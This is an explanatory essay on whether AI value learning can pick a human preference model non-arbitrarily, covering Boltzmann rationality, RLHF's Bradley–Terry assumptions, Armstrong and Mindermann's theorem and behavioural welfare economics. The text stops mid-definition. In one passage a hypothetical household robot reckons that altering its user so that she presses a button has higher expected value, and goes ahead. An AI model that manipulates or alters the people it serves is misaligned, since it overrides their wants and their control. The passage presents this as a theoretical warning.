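# Whether the choice of a human preference model for value learning can be non-arbitrary

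## What a preference model is and why a learning machine needs one

Value learning means having a machine infer what people want from evidence about them, instead of writing the machine's goal by hand. This is useful because people recognise acceptable behaviour much more easily than they can define it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how language models learn from human judgments. The evidence can be a record of choices, a set of ratings, or answers to questions. In an essay on the pitfalls of learning values from behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans stress that nobody observes a person's values directly. They give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A machine that assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk, while one that allows for ignorance can conclude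 that she wanted a drink.

A preference model is the set of assumptions that links what people do or say to what they want. The assumption about opening hours is one small piece of such a model. (Some engineers use the same phrase for a trained network that scores a chatbot's answers. The commoner name for that network is "reward model", and it is a product of the assumptions, not the assumptions themselves.)

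A policy is a full description of what a person or machine does in each situation. A reward function gives each state or action a number representing how much the person wants it, which economists call utility. In reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies a similar idea to chatbots. People say which of two answers they prefer, software fits a reward function to their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

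### The Boltzmann rule

All of these methods need a formula for how wants turn into choices. The crudest candidate is that people always pick what they want most, which fails as soon as somebody chooses differently on two similar days. The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

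P(c) ∝ exp(b · u(c))

Here u(c) is the utility that the person expects from option c, and b is a number that the modeller supplies or estimates. With only two options on the table the rule becomes

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-b(u(A) - u(B))))

Only the difference between the two utilities matters, and when they are equal the probability is one half. The number b represents how reliably the person is assumed to choose the better option. At b = 0 she chooses at random, and as b grows without limit, the probability that she chooses the better option approaches one.

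There are several justifications for using an exponential. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the two-option form by assuming that each option's utility gets a random disturbance, that the person takes whichever total is larger, and that the disturbances follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. A different curve would give a different formula. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) collects further justifications. The rule satisfies an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, by which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, and it also follows from some theories in which thinking takes energy.

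These are good reasons to choose a mathematical form, but much weaker reasons to think that people err in this way. Luce's axiom looks doubtful even in simple cases. If a person likes doughnuts and salad equally, the rule predicts that they will choose salad half the time, but adding a second tray of identical doughnuts as a separate option lowers that prediction to a third. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways (they overweight losses and respond to how a question is framed), whereas the Boltzmann rule treats all these departures as scatter around the right answer.

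### Ten lunches

Suppose a person eats at the same canteen ten times and takes the doughnut seven times and the salad three times. Under the two-option rule, the odds of doughnut to salad equal exp(b × gap), where the gap is u(doughnut) - u(salad). The observed odds are 7 to 3, so b × gap = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

The lunches determine only the product of b and the gap. If the machine assumes b = 1, the gap is 0.85. If it assumes b = 0.1, the gap is 8.5, because someone who chooses that carelessly but still picks the doughnut seven times in ten must strongly prefer it.

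This makes no difference to a machine that only has to know which lunch she prefers, because the doughnut wins either way. It matters when the machine weighs her preferences against someone else's. Suppose a colleague takes the salad nine times in ten, the canteen can serve only one dish, and the machine picks the dish with the larger total utility. With b = 1 for both people, the colleague's gap in favour of salad is ln(9), or 2.2, and salad wins. If an engineer decides that the first person is easily distracted and sets her b to 0.1, her gap in favour of the doughnut becomes 8.5. That outweighs the colleague's 2.2, so the machine picks doughnuts, although neither person has done anything differently.

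Ten lunches is a small sample. A fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time. Ten thousand lunches at the same rate would make the estimate of 0.85 much more precise, but they would not help to choose b.

The doughnut ranks above the salad whatever the value of b, but a model that includes temptation can reverse that ranking. Suppose that the doughnut brings 3 units of pleasure at once and 4.3 units of sluggishness and regret an hour later, while the salad counts as zero throughout. Suppose also that the person discounts hyperbolically, a pattern psychologists use to describe impatience. When she chooses, she divides the weight of anything d hours away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, an hour's delay halves the weight of the sluggishness and regret. At the counter the doughnut is then worth 3 - 2.15 = 0.85 more than the salad, so with b = 1 she takes it seven times in ten,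 as before. Over the whole afternoon, however, the doughnut is worth 3 - 4.3 = -1.3, so a machine with this model concludes that she prefers salad but keeps giving in to temptation.

Both accounts fit the ten lunches perfectly. They differ over the discounting, which the temptation model treats as a lapse. Somebody could accept every number in that model and still say impatience is part of what she wants, in which case the doughnut is ahead again by 0.85. Treating the discounting as a lapse is a normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as wanting or erring that observation alone cannot supply.

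The example simplifies an experiment by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. A figure on a grid of streets visited a doughnut shop in two episodes out of three and a vegetarian café in the other. A program that assumed no temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. A program that allowed for temptation put a probability of 0.59 on a preference for the café, because the figure took the long way round to get there. That detour makes sense for someone who expects to give in if she passes the doughnut shop. Richer behaviour can therefore help, provided that the machine's model treats detours as evidence about preferences.

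Evans and colleagues then put the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% (plus or minus 7 points) also said café, which is at most a small majority. This compares the answer with other people's intuitions rather than with a real diner's wishes, and the researchers list finding a better standard as future work.

Steinhardt and Evans found a larger difference between models' conclusions in a simulation of procrastination. Their character, Alice, has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. After observing her relax for six days, a program that assumed near-optimal choice assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, while one that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never did.

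### What language-model training assumes

One might expect the builders of current AI systems to have moved on to something richer than the two-option rule. In the published methods, mostly they have not. Zeng and colleagues describe it as heavily used for learning reward functions from comparisons, under its statistical name, the Bradley–Terry model. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, rests on the same formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) spells out what comes along with it:

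- preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
- a single number per answer captures everything that matters about it;
- only the difference between two numbers affects the choice;
- each comparison is independent of the others, with no effect of who made it.

The same text adds that real data often violate these assumptions. Halpern and colleagues state the last assumption more sharply, saying that standard methods treat the people who supply the comparisons as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy observations of a common truth.

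Because of the third item, the data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding 100 to the score of every possible answer to a given question leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward function becomes unique once somebody fixes the score of one reference answer. This gap in the evidence is fairly harmless, since the number they pick doesn't affect the ranking of answers to that question.

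*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically hold b constant, which amounts to assuming that all annotators are equally reliable on all questions. The paper's own baseline was b = 1. Horter, Markham and colleagues tested the assumption on reasoning problems that tempt people into known fallacies, with training data built so that the fallacious answer won three comparisons in four. For fixed values of b from 0.1 to 1, the trained model's accuracy collapsed to roughly the same level, about 1.7% on the larger set of problems. This largely fits the lunch arithmetic, since using one b for every comparison mostly stretches or shrinks the scale. When they instead lowered b for each comparison that a second language model flagged as probably biased, accuracy rose to 67.6%.

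That is a large gain, but it depended on problems with a correct answer. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences which bias obscures, and they concede that letting a language model overrule what people said risks paternalism. The risk seems tolerable when the model is correcting a fallacy in probability. But whether to eat a doughnut has no correct answer to check against, so the flagging program would have to contain somebody's view about whether a craving is a mistake.

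Training also no longer relies on comparisons alone. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) counts preference tuning as one of three stages, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Training for tone, tact and helpfulness still needs a theory of human choice, but training on mathematics problems with checkable answers does not. Lambert also notes that companies keep much frontier work private, so the published recipes may not match what the largest laboratories do.

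### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Someone who calls the choice of a preference model arbitrary could be making at least three different complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

A choice can be arbitrary because the evidence fits several rival answers equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination. The ten lunches support the plain rule and the temptation model equally. Asking the person does not remove the need for assumptions, because what she says is also behaviour that the machine has to interpret. If her doctor is listening, she may say she prefers salad even if she doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not remove the difficulty.

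A choice can also be arbitrary because it is groundless, meaning that no reason supports it. An underdetermined choice need not be groundless. If the machine only has to order the right number of doughnuts for next week, the plain rule predicts demand as well as the temptation model and is simpler to run. That is a good reason to use the plain rule, whichever model is true of the person.

Finally, a choice can be arbitrary because it is accidental, meaning that it depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the questions or who wrote the code. If the canteen put the doughnuts beside the till on exactly those seven days, the 0.85 reflects the layout of the counter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such irrelevant influences are common in training data. An annotator who picks one answer in 75% of contexts may have a real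 but weak preference, or may be responding to wording and presentation order, and Boltzmann-family models do not distinguish the two cases. In the paper's analysis of two feedback datasets, leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A decision about data cleaning, which few people would think of as a moral decision, therefore settled nearly a fifth of the verdicts, although the analysis does not show which verdicts were right.

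The modeller can also introduce accidents. Halpern and colleagues describe how a learned reward can shift with the number of near-identical paraphrases of an answer in the sample, as in the example of the second tray of doughnuts. An engineer who sets b = 1 because it is the software library's default has a reason of sorts, convenience, but the result still depends on what an earlier programmer happened to choose. Conversely, a rule that always favours the salad, applied identically to everyone, would not vary with the questionnaire or the programmer, but it would be groundless if nobody gave a reason for it.

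If behaviour cannot determine the preference model, anyone defending a particular model has to show that the choice is neither groundless nor accidental. The choice matters because, as Steinhardt and Evans warn, even a slight error in the model can sometimes lead a machine to infer a badly wrong reward function. There are five main proposals for what could justify one model over another.

The choice of a preference model could be justified in at least five ways. The first is to discover how a person's wants produce her behaviour, assuming there is a fact about this that psychology or neuroscience can find. The second is to choose the model that serves the purpose at hand, whether or not it is true, so a canteen's ordering system and a dietician's assistant might rightly use different ones. The third is to let the person decide, since she may have views about whether her cravings should count.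 The fourth is to choose a model that leads to what she would want with full information and long reflection. The fifth is to find terms that everyone affected could fairly accept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for a version of this in which the relevant stakeholders negotiate the standards that an AI system must meet.

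## What behaviour cannot settle

In the canteen example, observing ten thousand lunches would have been no more help than observing ten in choosing between the rival models. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that even a complete record of what a person does would not narrow the choice to one model.

Armstrong and Mindermann begin by being generous to the machine. They assume that it already knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up, and that it knows how the world responds to every action. It can predict everything she does, so further observation has nothing to add. The remaining task is to split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all of her skill, forgetfulness and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy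 π if the planner turns that reward function into that policy:

p(R) = π

Every compatible pair is a candidate decomposition of her behaviour.

### Every reward function fits

The basic theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives, which proves the theorem. This planner is absurd as psychology, but it is a valid function from reward functions to policies, so behaviour alone excludes no reward function.

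If the planner is fixed in advance, behaviour does constrain the reward function. Any planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward function, and usually rules out many others. But the constraint comes from the choice of planner, which still needs justifying.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. For example, shifting or stretching the whole scale of rewards leaves a person's ranking of her options unchanged. Some other ambiguities disappear once the machine has watched an optimal agent in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an ambiguity that comes from not knowing how well the person plans. New environments needn't reduce it, because a planner can be just as odd in each of them.

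This would matter little if all the surviving reward functions recommended similar actions. To show that they don't, Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about machines with a corrupted reward signal. It concerns regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one, as measured by a given reward function. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function gives it a regret of at least half the worst regret possible:

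max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Here π is the machine's own policy. A single decision shows where the half comes from. Suppose a machine must either wake someone or let her sleep. Rewards run from -1 to 1, so the largest possible regret is 2. If the machine always wakes her, its regret is 2 when sleep is worth 1 and waking is worth -1. If it tosses a fair coin, its worst-case expected regret is 1, and no other policy has a lower one.

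The bound is for the worst-case reward function, which may be very implausible. A machine that had reason to think some reward functions unlikely could do much better, but that reason would have to come from something other than behaviour.

### A snoozed alarm and a slice of cake

Suppose that Nora snoozes her alarm at seven every workday and eats a slice of cake whenever a colleague brings one in, and that these two habits are her whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that would fit her or anyone else. The table lists them with a more sensible pair. Getting up and declining the cake count as zero throughout.

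| Pair | Reward for snoozing | Reward for eating cake | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Snoozes and eats, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | -1 | -1 | Takes the lowest immediate reward |
| Sensible | 0.4 now, -0.6 later | 0.5 now, -0.2 later | Takes the highest total, but counts anything later at half |

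All four pairs reproduce her behaviour. The indifferent planner snoozes and eats the cake by construction. On both occasions, the greedy planner chooses 1 over 0 and the anti-greedy planner chooses -1 over 0. In the sensible pair, snoozing comes to 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1 and eating the cake to 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4, both above zero.

Now give each pair to a household robot that tries to maximise Nora's reward function.

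Under the indifferent pair, the robot has no reason to do or refrain from anything, so smashing the alarm clock is as good as mending it.

Under the greedy pair, Nora already gets the maximum reward, so the robot can leave her alone. But this reward function gives a 1 to whatever her policy has her do in each situation, including situations in which somebody is threatening her. If the robot frightened her into giving up cake, she would still get the maximum reward.

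Under the anti-greedy pair, everything she does is a mistake, so the robot pulls her out of bed and takes away the cake. If her policy includes looking before she crosses the road, the robot tries to stop her from looking.

Under the sensible pair, the robot counts later consequences in full. Snoozing is then worth 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2, and eating the cake is worth 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3. So the robot moves the alarm clock to the other side of the room and leaves the cake where it is.

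Other pairs that look sensible also fit Nora's behaviour. If the later harm from the cake is 0.8 instead of 0.2, she still eats it, because she counts that harm as only 0.4 when she decides, and 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1. But the cake is now worth 0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3 overall, so a robot with that reward function would hide it.

In the published conference reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, one reviewer objected that ambiguity in reward functions is already well known, and that existing methods perform well enough despite it. This is a good objection if a machine only has to imitate Nora, because any of the four pairs is enough for that. But the choice of pair matters when a machine tries to do better for Nora than she does for herself, which is one of the main reasons for learning a reward function instead of copying behaviour.

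An appendix to the paper describes how the ambiguity could also make manipulation attractive to a machine. Suppose the robot can alter Nora so that she single-mindedly presses a button. Her behaviour afterwards fits the story that she is rational and now values pressing the button. It also fits the story that she values what she always did and has lost the ability to pursue it. Say the robot puts 98% on the story of lost ability and 2% on the story of new values. If the unaltered Nora can get 10 points, while button-pressing is worth 1,000 points on the story of new values and nothing on the other, then altering her has an expected value of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and the robot goes ahead. (The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the appendix.)

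Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine overrides someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret. This definition covers the button, provided the machine already has the right reward function. As they point out, it also covers too much, because it has no neutral baseline. A robot that merely fails to make Nora perfectly rational would count as overriding her.

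### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and scientists' standard response to contrived explanations is to prefer simpler ones. The best-known formal version of this preference measures an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

This does not exclude the degenerate pairs. The simplest pair compatible with Nora's policy produces that policy when its planner is run on its reward function, so a program for the pair needs only a few extra instructions to become a program for the policy. A few more turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy one, they amount to "reward 1 for doing what this policy does, 0 for anything else" and "take the highest reward". If all these extra instructions take c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest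 compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language in which the instructions are short.

They also prove that every compatible pair has a mirror image of about the same complexity, made by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse the signs back before it chooses. In Nora's case, the mirror image of the sensible pair gives snoozing -0.4 now and 0.6 later, gives the cake -0.5 now and 0.2 later, and has a planner that takes the lowest total instead of the highest. Snoozing comes to -0.1 and the cake to -0.4, both below zero, so this planner also snoozes and eats the cake. But with later consequences counted in full, snoozing is worth 0.2 and the cake -0.3, so the robot muffles the alarm and throws away the cake, the opposite of what it did before.

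How much these results show depends on the size of c. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit. If a degenerate pair were 100 bits longer than the sensible one, it would start out about 10^30 times less likely, so a preference for simplicity would be enough to favour the sensible pair. A conference reviewer made a related complaint about the submitted draft, saying that the number of pairs at least as simple as the degenerate ones could grow exponentially with c, so the result means little without an upper limit on c.

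This complaint applies less to the mirror image. In Nora's case, the mirror image differs from the original by one word and four signs, and there's no obvious reason for either version to be longer. It is also the more worrying of the two results, because a robot that acts on it works directly against her.

Program length depends on the programming language, too. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair and everything else takes thousands of characters. Lengths in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as the designer likes. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, meaning those in which the wrapping and sign-flipping instructions are short enough, and they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem. Choosing a language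 because it favours the sensible pair relies on a prior judgment about which pair is sensible.

Other measures of simplicity run into similar trouble:

- Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs the paper needs an extra assumption, that planners can read the program behind a reward function, and it only sketches the proof.
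- Penalising complicated reward functions favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero everywhere. Penalising complicated planners favours the greedy one.
- Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated would remove all three. But a modeller could then combine them, for instance by using the indifferent pair before noon and the greedy pair afterwards.

### The step that remains a conjecture

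The conclusion that a preference for simplicity would select a degenerate pair depends on a further claim, that sensible pairs are much longer than the shortest ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and argue for it informally. A proof would need a precise definition of "sensible", and finding one would already solve most of the problem.

They point out that a sensible pair would have to contain a lot of detail. In one well-known experiment, the amount people would pay for goods depended partly on the last digits of their social security number, which they had just thought about. An account of people's real preferences would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

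This is not a strong argument by itself, because Nora's policy already contains all of that detail. Any program that predicts what she will pay for chocolate must include the effect of the digits. A sensible pair has to add a set of labels to the policy. Nora pays more for chocolate that tastes better, and she pays more after thinking of a high number, but a sensible pair labels only the second effect as an error.

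The better argument is that such labels do not follow from the policy in any simple way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite two studies. In one, Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently. In the other, people disagreed about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the labels depend on who applies them and what that person has just heard, then specifying one set of labels takes extra information, and therefore extra length.

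The conjecture could still be false if the shortest program for predicting Nora simulates a mind that has certain wants and pursues them badly. The sensible pair would then be the shortest way to produce her policy, its labels would add no length, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer programs built around it. Neither proof excludes this. Armstrong and Mindermann reply in part that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success, which they call indicative but not a proof. This evidence seems weak, since physicists haven't finished their search for the laws of physics either, and few people conclude that those laws must be complicated.

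The comparison with physics suggests another objection, that the same argument would cast doubt on the laws of nature. A bare list of everything that happens could replace those laws, yet nobody doubts them for that reason. But rival laws usually predict different results for some experiment, whereas all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour from Nora in every situation, so no experiment on her behaviour could distinguish between them.

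The reviewers criticised the same weak point in their published reviews. The complexity of sensible pairs was a formal assumption in the submitted draft, and one reviewer called it strong and unjustified, though the authors' response later persuaded that reviewer to raise the score. Another objected that the paper made strong claims about human beings without testing any. This objection doesn't affect the theorems, which hold for any policy, but it has some force against the conjecture, because how complicated a sensible account of a person would be is partly an empirical question.

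The proofs show that a machine cannot rely on a preference for simplicity to tell a reward function from its opposite, so it needs some further assumption. Nobody has shown that this preference would lead the machine to a degenerate pair.

### What extra assumptions buy

A few added assumptions can make a great deal learnable. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, 1 - c the cost of failing to treat someone who is, and q the probability of a heart attack given the records and test results. Treating then has an expected cost of (1 - q)c, and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 - c). A doctor who minimises expected cost therefore treats whenever

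q ≥ c

An observer can infer c from the risk at which the doctor switches from sending patients home to treating them. If she treats patients at 11% risk and sends them home at 9%, then c is about 0.1, and she counts a missed heart attack as roughly nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

This works only because the doctor is uncertain. If the tests were perfect, every doctor would treat the sick and send the healthy home, whatever value she gave to c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that c cannot be identified in that case. When the tests are imperfect, the number of decisions an observer needs to estimate c grows in proportion to 1/(density × margin of error), where the density measures how many cases fall near the doctor's threshold. Halving the margin of error therefore takes about twice as many decisions.

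The doctor needn't be optimal, either. Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer can still recover c if the doctor ignores some of the patient's data, as long as she uses the best rule that ignores it. Under a further technical condition, the observer doesn't need to know which data the doctor ignores.

Laidlaw and Russell remove the ambiguity with two assumptions. The first is that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one. Nobody would dispute this in a hospital, but it is needed to rule out the mirror image, a doctor who wants her patients to die and keeps failing to bring it about. The second is that the doctor's choices reflect the true probabilities. Without it, a doctor who doubles every risk in her head and has c = 0.2 would start treating at a true risk of 10%, exactly like an accurate doctor with c = 0.1, and an observer could not tell them apart however many heart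 attacks he saw.

Fixing the planner still leaves some ambiguity about the reward function. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover the exact reward function, and they cite Joar Skalse and co-authors, among others, on its underspecification by the evidence. Theorists use the term "partial identifiability" when the evidence narrows the reward function to a set of candidates but not to a single one.

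For example, any reward function that explains Nora's route to the office can be changed without affecting her best routes, by adding half a point for arriving at the tram stop and subtracting half a point for leaving it. Every journey that ends at the office has the same total as before, so observing her best routes could not reveal the change. This is harmless in a machine that only recommends routes, but a machine that could strand her at the tram stop would receive an extra half point for doing so.

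Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what a machine can learn from someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film-goer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. Their first model assumes only that she learns well enough for her average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, to shrink towards zero. The machine can then identify the best option simply by guessing that it is whatever she chose last time. Its total loss exceeds hers by at most a fixed amount.

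In this model, it cannot learn how much better the best option is. The researchers prove that for any method of estimating the actual reward numbers, there is a learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to time. This makes sense, since someone who always ends up with thrillers might find comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

Recovering the numbers requires a stronger model, in which the film-goer follows the Boltzmann rule and her estimates of what she likes become accurate over time. The machine counts how often she chooses each genre and looks for the rewards that would produce those frequencies. The error has a proven limit, but the machine must be given the rationality parameter (b in the canteen example) and some convention for the overall level of the rewards. Comparable guarantees for the Boltzmann learner on the paper's other two measures of error are conjectured but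 not yet proven.

Both models include the assumption that people end up choosing well. If Nora is still snoozing after ten years, a machine that assumes she has learned to choose well must conclude that snoozing is best for her. That may be true, but we would also expect someone with a stubborn bad habit to keep snoozing for ten years.

### Whether this is Hume's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of David Hume's is-ought problem. Hume argued that no set of facts about how things are entails a conclusion about how they ought to be, unless one adds a premise that already contains an "ought". In their version, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". They also put the point in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function R explains the policy π, a machine must average over all possible planners:

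P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over planners p

P(p) is the probability the machine assigns to each planner before it considers the behaviour. Without P(p), the left-hand side cannot be calculated.

The formula is correct, but it is not obviously about "ought". Whether Nora wants to get up at seven is a question about Nora, and answering it would not settle whether anybody ought to help her do it. A malicious machine that could read her wants perfectly could use that knowledge to torment her. The theorem mostly establishes a gap between facts about her behaviour and what may be another kind of fact, her wants. Norms become relevant when somebody has to decide which of her choices are mistakes, because calling a choice a mistake means saying that she ought to have chosen differently, at least by her own standards.

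In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies Hume's argument to every method that learns values from data. Someone who prefers answer A to answer B may be expressing a deep commitment, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence the system. The recorded choice is the same in each case. Spizzirri argues that no amount of behavioural data would resolve the ambiguity, because what a person chose does not establish what she ought to choose.

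These examples do not quite support that conclusion. Whether a preference is a whim or a commitment is a psychological question, and one ordinary way to investigate it is to ask the person again a week later, in private. This test also needs assumptions (that whims fade, and that people conform less when nobody is watching), but psychologists can study whether they hold. Spizzirri is right, though, that more data won't settle whether a commitment deserves more weight than a whim.

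He also considers the reply that designers could assume a normative framework and use data to fill in the details. He answers that this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it", since assuming that values take the form of a utility function is itself a normative commitment. That seems true, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because Armstrong and Mindermann recommend moving the gap into a stated assumption, which people can then give reasons for or against. Spizzirri makes a similar point about moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Even if such facts exist, designers would still need a way to tell whether the behaviour in their data tracks them.

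*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) discusses a more direct way to get from facts to norms, using the premise that machines ought to have our values. It grants that this premise, combined with facts about people's values, allows a normative conclusion, but accepts the move only "to a point". Nora's case shows one limit. Under this premise, the robot ought to value whatever Nora values, but her behaviour is compatible with her valuing the lie-in, the early start, or nothing at all.

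Fields other than ethics need assumptions too. Nobody can deduce that the sun will rise tomorrow from the fact that it always has, without assuming that the future will resemble the past. People also constantly infer what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not get from observation. That explains why Nora's friends might all say she would like to get up earlier, but it doesn't show that they are right. Observation can test a forecast of the sunrise, but Nora's behaviour can't test her friends' shared assumption, because rival assumptions predict the same behaviour.

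Nora herself may have evidence that her friends lack. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* observes that people seem to learn about their own values in much the way they learn about anything else, which suggests that they have some evidence about those values. It proposes that the brain treats its own reward signals as evidence about what the person values. If Nora feels wretched on every rushed morning, she learns something about how much she wanted the lie-in. This is a hypothesis about brains, not an experimental result, and one could still ask why those signals should have authority over her other opinions. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule it out, because a policy describes only what Nora does and leaves out the signals inside her head.

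## The view that the right model can be discovered

Someone can accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and still think there is a fact about what Nora wants. Her behaviour fits every reward function, but behaviour may not be the only evidence. Economists, philosophers, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have suggested different sources of further evidence.

### Removing the mistakes

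Economists traditionally assumed that choices reveal stable preferences, which do not depend on how the options are presented. Experiments have repeatedly contradicted this. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes one that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler ran with coffee mugs. Some students said, for a range of sums, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Others were given a mug first and said at which of those sums they would sell it. Students in both groups ended up with either a mug or money, but the choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and the sellers at $7.12.

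Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. In value-learning terms, this approach attributes the mistakes to the planner and treats whatever remains as the reward function.

Purification is sometimes uncontroversial. Energy companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that these customers are making a mistake, since everybody would rather pay less for the same amount of electricity. Price ranks the tariffs objectively, so an economist can check a customer's choice against that ranking. It is hard to defend both valuations of the mug at once, but there is no similar ranking to show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

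Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a more formal version of purification in 2001. In their approach, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's earlier, inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical risks. She fits prospect theory to these answers, a descriptive theory in which people give extra weight to losses and distort probabilities. She then resets the loss weight and the distortion to neutral values and acts on the preferences that remain.

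Infante and colleagues ask where the supposed error lies, and test the method on the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from each option, which should not change the choice under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Under the formula, these people count as having misjudged the probabilities. But the experimenter has just told them the probabilities, and they could repeat them correctly, so they may simply care about certainty.

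The normative assumption in purification is the decision about which influences on a choice count as mistakes. Infante and colleagues argue that purifiers obscure this decision by picturing people as having an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser inside a faulty psychological shell. They know of no psychological evidence for such an agent, and they argue against it with a thought experiment. In a cafeteria, Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect information, attention, memory and self-control. He knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But this knowledge may not settle how to weigh health against enjoyment. If it doesn't, he can take whichever is at the front without making any error of reasoning, and there is no consistent preference between cake and fruit underneath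 Joe's mistakes.

Defenders of purification deny that they need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that they can rely on structural rationality, which philosophers generally understand as coherence among a person's attitudes, whatever process produced them. This avoids the dubious psychology, but coherence only forbids a student from holding both valuations of the mug, and either one would be coherent by itself.

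Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, thinks that defenders of purified preferences have to say whether these preferences are actual or hypothetical. If they are actual states of mind, then everyone who makes the Allais choices is acting against her own better judgment, which seems false. If they are hypothetical, defenders have to explain why what a person would want under other conditions has authority over what she wants now. That explanation would have to come from a theory of idealised preferences, not from a discovery about her mind. Economists still disagree about this. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answers Sugden's criticisms, while Sugden maintains that most of the field relies on an inner rational agent.

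### Respecting choices without looking behind them

Sugden also directs this charge at an approach that makes do without hidden preferences. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define a person's welfare by what she chooses, on the ground that choices deserve respect as choices and not as clues to something else. Let X be a menu and d an "ancillary condition", a circumstance that may affect the choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to welfare, such as the position of the cake. Let C(X, d) be whatever the person is willing to choose in that situation. Then x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if

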